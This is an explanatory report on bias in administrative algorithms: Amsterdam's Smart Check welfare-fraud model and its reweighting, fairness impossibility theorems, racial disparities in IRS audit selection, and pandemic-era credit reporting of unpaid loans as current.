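Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model in 2019, while Rotterdam's was still in use. The model, Smart Check, screened people applying for benefits, whereas Rotterdam's scored people already receiving them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials also hoped to keep people out of debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

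The city tested the model for bias, adjusted the training data when the results were poor, and then tried the model on live applications. Few public bodies have tested a bias correction this thoroughly.

### The model and its label

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

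The model was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's, it builds a score from many small decision trees, but each tree uses only one or two features, so staff can see how much each feature added to a score.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The label "investigation-worthy" meant that an official had judged that a case deserved a closer look, not that the person had broken a rule. The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. More than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that the model could learn caseworkers' past bias against an ethnic group.

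More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary work.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

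European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals. For the original model, these gave the following results:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
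| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the third measure, the false discovery rate, and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The first three measures are linked, because the false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, and about a third of those flags (177) were wrong. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, and about 40 percent of those flags (137) were wrong. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right, but the model flagged so many more of them that it also wrongly flagged more.

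The false positive rate divides the same wrong flags by a smaller number of people, only those who needed no investigation. The figures imply that this group included 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants. The rest, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch and 47 percent of the Dutch, had the label "investigation-worthy".

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. But that measure can also be defended as fair, since a flag should be equally reliable whoever receives it.

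### How reweighting works

The city then reweighted the training data, giving some cases more influence than others. In the standard version of this method, a developer:

1. counts the training cases for each combination of group and label;
2. works out how many there would be if the label were equally common in both groups;
3. divides the second number by the first to get a weight for each combination;
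4. trains the model again, so that a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much as usual.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 40 percent of Western applicants and 60 percent of non-Western applicants have the label:

| Nationality | Label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western | Not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
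| Non-Western | Investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western | Not investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same four combinations. After reweighting, a feature that had predicted the label only because it was more common among non-Western applicants no longer helps the model predict it. The developer needs people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model does not use it.

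On the test data, the reweighting worked as intended. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

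However, the city corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. A city spokesperson later said the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially after reweighting.

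### What the impossibility theorems prove

Lighthouse Reports calls this last result "mathematically guaranteed", which is a stronger claim than the theorems behind it support. It argues that if groups differ in how often they have the label, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share flagged, or in both.

They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Her equation, rewritten in the terms used here, is

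false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × D

where r is again the recorded rate, FDR is the false discovery rate and D is the share of people with the recorded outcome whom the model flags. Suppose a model has a false discovery rate of one third and a D of 50 percent in both groups. With Amsterdam's values for r, 60 and 47 percent, the false positive rates must be 37.5 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 22.2 percent for Dutch ones. No amount of tuning can make all three quantities equal while r differs, unless the model makes no wrong flags or flags nobody.

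Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have it also get the same average score in each group.

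All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if one of these cases is approximately true. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers.

Neither result implies that narrowing one gap must widen another. Suppose Amsterdam had cancelled a randomly chosen quarter of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants. The share flagged would have fallen from 53 to 40 percent, the false positive share from 17.7 to 13.3 percent and the false positive rate from 44 to 33 percent, all closer to the Dutch figures. Random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion, so the false discovery rate would have stayed at about 33 percent and the gap in that rate would not have changed.

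This would be a poor policy, since the city would miss more justified cases and would treat people differently because of their nationality. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that Dutch equal-treatment law allows such treatment only in specific exceptions. But the example shows that the trade-off in Amsterdam was not mathematically necessary. It more likely arose because reweighting gave the model no new information, so the model had to include weaker cases to flag more Dutch applicants.

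*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) corrects a related misreading by explaining that scores can be well calibrated in each group while error rates are equal across groups. This is possible if calibration is measured on the scores and error rates are measured on the yes-or-no decisions made from them.

The theorems also take the recorded outcome as given. If Amsterdam's officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the true rates could be closer together than 60 and 47 percent, or even equal, and part of the conflict between the measures would come from the labels.

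### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while city sources put its start in April. If the model flagged an application, an employee checked whether it deserved investigation. A second employee then investigated, and a third made the final decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' flags.

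*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because more flags with about the same accuracy would mean more wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence, since it published the underlying totals, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results when it reran the tests. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither account could compare the two methods on the same applications.

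Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council agreed to end the project the following April.

### Why the pilot went wrong

The cut-off explains much of the increase in investigations. About half the training cases had the label, so a score of 0.56 meant odds of 1.27 to 1 among cases like those. In ordinary work, about 7 percent of people had the label. If the two populations differed only in how common the label was, the same score in ordinary work meant odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.10 to 1, which is a 9 percent chance of being investigation-worthy, and the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to restore the intended 56 percent. The true share may be higher than 7 percent, because caseworkers miss some cases, but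 probably not by enough to justify 0.56.

The earlier tests could easily have missed this problem. In the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, about half of the people had the label, much as in the training data. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer investigations and probably more accurate flags, so the pilot may have made the model look worse than it was. But everyone faced the same cut-off, and there is no obvious reason why setting it too low would reverse the bias.

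The weights may have overcorrected for nationality if the applicants in 2023 differed from those in the older data. That would not directly explain why the bias between men and women also reversed, since the city had not reweighted by sex.

Chance could account for some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of the women and 9 percent of the men. The relative difference would be 22 percent, but the gap would be only 16 people, and chance alone would produce one at least that large almost one time in five. If the shares were 22 and 18 percent, chance would produce a gap at least as large about one time in 20. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for either a lasting bias against women or a fair model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

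The labels are a deeper problem, because they affected both the training and the tests. In the reweighting example, suppose 100 of the 300 labeled non-Western applicants were labeled wrongly. Reweighting would reduce the weight of those 100 cases and the 200 correct ones by the same factor, so the model would still learn the traits of people whom officials had wrongly suspected. Other methods try to model the errors in the labels, which reweighting does not do.

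Officials also decided which flags counted as wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 60 flags in each group are justified. If officials confirm 60 of the Dutch flags but 70 of the non-Dutch ones, the records will show 40 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 30 for non-Dtuch applicants. The model would seem biased against Dutch applicants because officials were harsher towards non-Dutch ones. This might help explain why both the caseworkers and the pilot appeared to treat Dutch applicants unfairly, but nobody has tested it. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the original model showed the opposite pattern.

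The city's data scientists had accepted labels as a starting point before, for a model used to find illegal holiday rentals. They also chose reweighting for that model, and wrote in an article on Openresearch.amsterdam that "in this case we generally trust the labels". They treated a ratio of false positive rates between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. If the city had applied the same limits to the false positive share in Smart Check, the original ratio of 1.29 between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants would have been too high, but the pilot's ratio of 1.22 between women and men would have been acceptable.

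### Disagreement over the decision

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before the pilot. In March 2022 it called on the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response but continued the project. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters that everyone on the council had been against the model. She also regarded the existing process as discriminatory.

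Other reviewers, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, had approved the project, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, disagreed. He warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The wider gap for parents supports this concern. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. In a report commissioned by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts similarly concludes that metrics and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination, partly because so much depends on what happens to people after they are flagged.

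De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. A longer trial with a higher cut-off would have shown whether the reversed bias persisted, but a larger sample would not have corrected the labels. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, ruled out another attempt to use AI to assess applicants. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and officials had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year.

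Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it had made no systematic attempt to correct. Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

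## Tax audits: checking the record against a random sample

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns alongside its ordinary audits and can tell the two apart. Rotterdam mixed its random investigations with the rest, and Amsterdam could not check whether its officials' past judgements had been right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, including IRS and Treasury staff, used the IRS's random sample to investigate why the agency audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

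### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS uses ordinary audits, which it calls operational, to find unpaid tax. It completed about 780,000 of them on the 148 million individual returns for 2014, or one for every 190 returns. It keeps most of its selection rules confidential, but two of its systems are partly public. The Discriminant Function, or DIF, scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax due significantly. The Dependent Database checks claims for tax credits, partly against birth and child custody records, and no examiner reviews the returns it selects.

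The IRS closed roughly 626,000 individual audits in the 2022 fiscal year and conducted 85 percent of them by mail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. If a taxpayer does not answer the letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim. As with Robodebt and MiDAS, the resulting record may show only that someone failed to reply.

The IRS runs random audits through its National Research Program. It sorts returns into groups by income and credits claimed, picks some at random from each group, and has examiners check them almost line by line. It samples some groups more heavily than others, so it weights the results. If it audits one in 5,000 returns in a group, each audited return counts as 5,000.

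The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also trains DIF on these results and not on operational audits, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). DIF therefore avoids the problem of selective labels.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

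The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12 percent of the population is Black, which gives starting odds of 12 to 88. If a person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the method multiplies the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which raises the probability to about 77 percent. This assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. That is probably untrue, but the method has worked reasonably well in practice.

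The researchers then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways. The probabilistic estimate splits each return between the groups, so a return with a 77 percent probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. Because this mixes the groups, it understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability. The linear estimate fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability rises from 0 to 1 and takes the difference between the two ends. It overstates the gap if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability also face more audits, perhaps because they have lower incomes.

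To test both conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where many voters state their race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

The probabilistic estimate of the IRS audit rate is 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a ratio of 2.9. The linear estimate gives a ratio of 4.7. Comparable gaps appear in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

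### The earned income tax credit

Much of the gap arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. About 19 percent of taxpayers claimed it in 2014, and the IRS audited them more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

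Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' preferred calculation. Around 70 percent comes from the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants, although that share ranges from 32 to 83 percent under other ways of dividing the gap. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, because the IRS selects these returns largely automatically and without using race.

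### Separating selection from underreporting

Black claimants might simply have underreported more tax. Operational audits cannot settle this, because their labels are selective.

Suppose a group has 100,000 claimants. The IRS audits 2,000 of them and finds that 600 underreported by $2,000 to $3,000. If the random sample shows that 10 percent of the whole group underreported by that much, then 10,000 people did, and the IRS audited 6 percent of them. Elzayn and colleagues made this calculation for each race and each level of underreporting.

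Black claimants tended to underreport somewhat larger amounts, but at every level of underreporting, the IRS audited them more often than non-Black claimants. The claimants who underreported the most were disproportionately non-Black. Differences in underreporting therefore cannot fully explain the gap in audit rates.

### What happens when the target changes

The researchers next simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They pooled random audits from 2010 to 2014, treated the EITC claimants among them as the whole population, and selected 1.45 percent, the actual audit rate for claimants. One set of simulations ranked returns by total underreported tax and the other by overclaimed refundable credits alone. The researchers did each ranking both with the amounts examiners had found, which no agency could know in advance, and with a machine-learning model's predictions.

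| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Total underreported tax, known amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, known amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

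Changing what the model predicted reversed the gap. The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to the IRS's actual audit rates, and according to government documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for such credits. This evidence is indirect because the real formula is confidential, but it is fairly strong.

The two targets capture different mistakes. Suppose one claimant lists a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year, and another hides $80,000 of business income and so appears poor enough for the EITC. The false claim for the nephew costs the government a few thousand dollars, all in credits. The hidden income costs much more, but mostly in ordinary tax, which a model of overclaimed credits doesn't count. Credits are also capped, at $6,143 for the EITC in 2014, while there is no limit on how much income someone can hide.

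In the random sample, 27 percent of Black claimants and 16 percent of others had wrongly claimed a dependent. One likely reason is that people generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be in the top 1 percent for hidden business income.

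A model can also be trained to predict either whether a return contains any error or how many dollars are missing. Suppose return A has a 90 percent chance of a $500 error and return B has a 30 percent chance of a $20,000 error. A yes-or-no model would rank A first, but a dollar model would rank B first because its expected error is $6,000, compared with $450 for A. This choice alone did not explain the racial gap. When Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict whether an error exceeded $100, the gap was larger than with dollar amounts for total underreported tax but smaller for overclaimed credits. Whether the models predicted total underreported tax or overclaimed credits had a much clearer effect on the gap.

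Inaccurate predictions also widened the gap, from 1.08 percentage points with known overclaims to 1.75 with predicted ones. One possible reason is that administrative records are incomplete. Among returns with children claimed for the EITC, the father's Social Security number was missing from the birth records for 54 percent of Black taxpayers and 37 percent of others. A Black father may therefore find it harder to pass an automatic check that a child is his. When the researchers removed six inputs closely associated with race from their own model, the gap shrank substantially and the model still detected about as much in overclaimed credits.

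The IRS has practical reasons for its approach. An EITC audit costs about $23 on average, or $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Targeting total underreported tax would raise the share of audits that go to these business returns from 3 to 93 percent and multiply audit costs nearly tenfold. The researchers estimate that the additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first. Even with the share of business returns held at its current level, targeting total underreported tax produced a smaller gap than the current approach.

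### Random audits and their cost

The random sample made this analysis possible, but random audits are expensive and often burden people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues, another team with IRS members, looked for a way to raise revenue and estimate the tax gap with the same audits.

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, has four main steps:

1. Predict how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
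2. Group returns with similar predictions.
3. Draw returns by lot, with better odds for groups that have higher predictions.
4. Divide each audit result by the return's chance of selection before estimating the total.

Suppose 1,000 high-risk returns are missing $5,000 each on average and 9,000 low-risk returns are missing $200 each. The true average is $680. If the IRS audits 10 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, it finds $500,000 in 100 returns and $18,000 in 90. The average across the audited returns is $2,726, about four times the true average. Dividing each group's total by its chance of selection gives $5 million and $1.8 million, which, spread over all 10,000 returns, brings the average back to $680. Ensign and colleagues' correction for patrols uses the same principle. The method fails if some returns have no chance of selection, because there are no audit results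 from those returns to weight.

The test used random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating each year's sample as the whole population and allowing 600 audits a year. The table gives average results over 20 runs. Bias is how far the estimates of missing tax were off on average, and spread is how much they varied between runs.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
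| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Partly random, more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Partly random, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The partly random method found nearly as much tax as auditing only the highest predictions, and it almost eliminated the bias. However, the large spread of its estimates is a serious drawback. With 600 audits, its estimate for a single year would typically be further from the truth than the biased estimate, which has an error of about 19 percent from bias and spread combined. Increasing the number of audits reduces spread but may not reduce bias. With 15,000 audits, the partly random method's spread would fall from 31 percent to roughly 6 percent.

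### What examiners miss

These studies treat random audit results as the truth, although an examiner's finding is also an administrative record. Selecting returns at random removes the bias in who gets audited, but it doesn't correct for income the examiner misses.

The IRS adjusts its estimates for this with a technique called detection controlled estimation, described in *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS compares different examiners' results for the same type of income, controlling for other factors, and estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. It generally needs at least 15 returns with that type of income from each examiner. In a simple case, two examiners audit similar sets of returns, and one finds $200,000 of hidden income while the other finds $100,000. The IRS would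 assume the second examiner missed $100,000 and raise the total from $300,000 to $400,000.

For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors (people who run an unincorporated business), the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

The technique estimates d, the recording rate in the record equation, relative to the best examiner, who may also miss things. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different potential problems from the programme's usual examiners. If the usual examiners all miss a problem, comparing them with one another will not reveal it. The adjustment can also be too large, because an examiner who wrongly disallows legitimate items may look like the best one. IRS officials told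 GAO they did not know whether the technique overestimates or underestimates the missing tax, and could not audit the same taxpayer twice to find out.

The adjustment is also more useful for estimating a national total than for correcting training data, because it can suggest that sole proprietors hid another $46 billion in tax but can't identify which of them did. A model trained on the examiners' findings would still learn to classify people who successfully hid income as honest.

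Elzayn and colleagues do not expect this to matter much for their results, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with high incomes. However, some EITC claimants hide large business incomes. If examiners missed more of that income and the people hiding it were disproportionately non-Black, labels that included the missed income would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

### The IRS response and the use of AI

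In May 2024 GAO also reviewed how the IRS selects returns that claim refundable credits. The IRS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations and had set up teams on audit disparities and trustworthy analytics, according to The Tax Adviser's *Bias possible in IRS program for auditing refundable credit returns*. One of its goals for these audits was still a low "no-change" rate, the share of audits that end without an adjustment. That goal favours returns that are likely to contain an error, regardless of the error's size.

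The random sample has shrunk from about 14,000 returns a year to about 4,000, and the IRS stopped using its traditional sampling method after tax year 2019. AI models now score returns for the risk and likely size of errors. For tax year 2021, the IRS selected 1,500 returns at random from groups based partly on how useful they could be for training the models on new kinds of error, and chose another 2,500 that were more likely to lead to a large tax change. Only the draw of 1,500 gave every return a chance of selection. The sample used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns a year and now includes fewer than 500, so a repeat of Elzayn and colleagues' study would be much less precise.

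To make up for the smaller sample, the IRS is exploring ways to combine it with operational audits. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection Models* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration proposed using more audit results. It found that existing models had led to many audits that ended with no change, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. More data could help, but to use operational results safely, the IRS would need to record each return's chance of selection and whether any adjustment was made only because the taxpayer didn't reply.

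The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency did not report 65 of them publicly, and GAO found that even the internal list was incomplete. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026). In November an IRS official said the agency was testing an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other models have flagged a return, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026).

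Money (2026) reported that the agency has also lost nearly a third of its audit staff. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found that the cuts happened quickly and many experienced employees left. If their replacements find less hidden income, the new audit records will make taxpayers look more honest, and models trained on those records will predict less hidden income.

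## Unpaid loans reported as current

In March 2020, the US Congress passed a law that required lenders to report many loans as "current" even if they knew nobody was paying them. Congress wanted to protect people who lost income in the COVID-19 pandemic from years of bad credit. This largely worked, but it left credit files in which the same entry could describe someone who had paid every month or someone who had paid nothing.

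### What a credit file holds

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep credit files on more than 200 million US residents. According to FinRegLab's research brief *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020), about 15,000 creditors voluntarily supply the data in a shared format called Metro 2. For each account, they report details such as the credit limit, the amount due and whether the account is current or late. Negative entries stay in the file for seven to ten years.

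A credit score turns the file into a number that ranks people by risk. FICO, whose scores many US lenders use, bases 35 percent of its score on payment history and 30 percent on amounts owed. The rest depends on the length of credit history, new credit and the mix of credit types.

The exact formulas are secret, but what they predict is public. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) explains that the Equifax Risk Score predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within 24 months. To train such a model, a developer needs each borrower's file at one date for the inputs and the following 24 months of records for the label. A misleading "current" in the inputs can make a struggling borrower look reliable, and one in the later records can cause a borrower who stopped paying to be labeled a success.

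### What the law required

The reporting rule was section 4021 of the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, publishes the text as *SEC. 4021. CREDIT PROTECTION DURING COVID–19*. The rule applied when a lender agreed to pause, reduce or otherwise ease payments for someone affected by the pandemic. If the borrower kept to the agreement, the lender had to report the account

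- as current, if it was current before the agreement;
- with its existing late status, if it was already late, unless the borrower caught up.

The rule did not apply to accounts that the lender had already written off as losses.

"Current" was true in a narrow sense, because a borrower whom the lender has excused from paying has not missed a payment. It becomes an institutional fiction when a lender or a model treats it as evidence that the borrower paid. Congress went further for federal student loans by suspending payments automatically and, in section 3513, requiring the Education Department to have each suspended payment reported "as if it were a regularly scheduled payment made by a borrower".

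### Codes that mark a pause

Metro 2 lets lenders explain an account's status with special comment codes, such as AW for a borrower affected by a disaster and CP for forbearance, an agreed pause or reduction in payments. Lenders can also enter a D, for "deferred", in the account's monthly payment history. The comment codes are optional and undated, and they disappear from the file when the lender stops sending them, while the D stays in the payment history. A developer who obtained a file in 2023 could therefore see a D from 2020 but not a CP code from that year, unless someone had saved an older copy of the file.

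Scoring companies treated the codes differently. VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus own, ignored late payments in months when an account had only a disaster code. For accounts in forbearance or deferral, it still counted past late payments but left out the deferred balance when calculating how much of their available credit people were using. FICO ignored the comment codes in its scores but took the D into account. FICO (2020) warned lenders that comment codes alone would not protect a borrower's score and that the reported payment status still counted.

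These codes could also harm borrowers. In May 2020 Great Lakes, a company that handled federal student loans, reported 4.8 million borrowers' suspended payments as deferred. This probably lowered many of their credit scores, according to *Warren, Merkley, Colleagues Demand Education Department Hold Student Loan Servicer Great Lakes* (2020), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The company told ABC7 Chicago that it had listed these borrowers as current with "deferred" payments of $0, whereas other companies had listed theirs as current with payments of $0. In its *FAQ* on the pandemic, VantageScore said it had adjusted its models to minimise the harm from such codes. Some mortgage lenders reportedly rejected refinancing applications because the borrower had an AW or CP code, even if the borrower was paying in full.

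### Mortgages in forbearance

About 7 percent of mortgages were in forbearance by May 2020, according to *Keeping Borrowers Current in a Pandemic* (2021), published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. In a study for the Boston Fed, Kowalik, Liu and Wang wanted to know how many of these borrowers had stopped paying. The codes were too incomplete to use for this, so they looked for mortgages that lenders reported as current although the balance had not fallen for three months.

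In September 2020, 5.2 percent of households with one mortgage were not paying it but were reported as current, as were about 10 percent of those in the lowest quarter of credit scores. By then, the scores of households that had stopped paying in March had fallen behind those of households that had paid throughout by only 4.8 points in the lowest quarter and 1.5 points in the highest.

Households that missed their first quarter of mortgage payments in 2019 lost 11 to 14 credit score points, while those in forbearance in 2020 lost about one. Both drops are far smaller than the 40 to 100 points that FinRegLab reports for one late account. The study averaged the scores of two household members and inferred missed payments from balances, which may have made the drops look smaller.

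The average household credit score rose seven points between March and September, even though unemployment reached 14.8 percent. Forbearance was not the main reason, since households that had stopped paying under a pause made up less than 2 percent of the sample. Kowalik and colleagues calculate that if each of these households had lost 13 points, the average gain by June would have been 4.1 points instead of 4.4. Lower credit card use explained about 30 percent of the rise for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40 to 45 percent for the rest. Government payments and lockdowns probably helped people reduce their card balances.

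The New York Fed's *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) reports that about 8 percent of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already late. Lenders reported most of these as current, in some cases without receiving a payment. Only about 30 percent kept the late status that section 4021 required unless the borrower caught up. The economists attribute the variation in reporting to the practices of the companies that collect the payments. Part of the explanation may be that some lenders' computer systems could not preserve a late status, as FinRegLab had reported.

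The same companies still reported these loans as late to the investors who owned them. As with Connecticut's traffic tickets, a second record contradicted the first, but the credit file did not include it.

Forbearance is also an imperfect sign of non-payment. In each month from June 2020, between 30 and 40 percent of borrowers in forbearance made their payment anyway. They seem to have arranged the pause as a precaution.

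### The student loan pause and its end

The government repeatedly extended the student loan pause, to a total of 43 months. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) tracks its effect on credit scores. The median score of borrowers who had been late in 2019 but not in default rose from 501 to 575 in a year. In late 2022 the Fresh Start programme marked defaulted loans as current too, and the median score of borrowers who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 to 608. The share of student borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from 36.3 percent in 2019 to 28.3 percent in 2024.

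Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year the government kept missed payments out of credit files. When a loan passed 90 days late, the Education Department reset it to current. In this period "current" was false, because the payments were due and borrowers had missed them. Using the department's data, the economists estimated that 15.6 percent of student debt, owed by 9.7 million borrowers, was more than 30 days late by September 2024. Credit files showed less than 1 percent of student debt as at least 90 days late.

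That figure jumped to nearly 8 percent in the first quarter of 2025, when late payments returned to the files. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) breaks down the borrowers who were newly late:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Newly late borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
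| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 |

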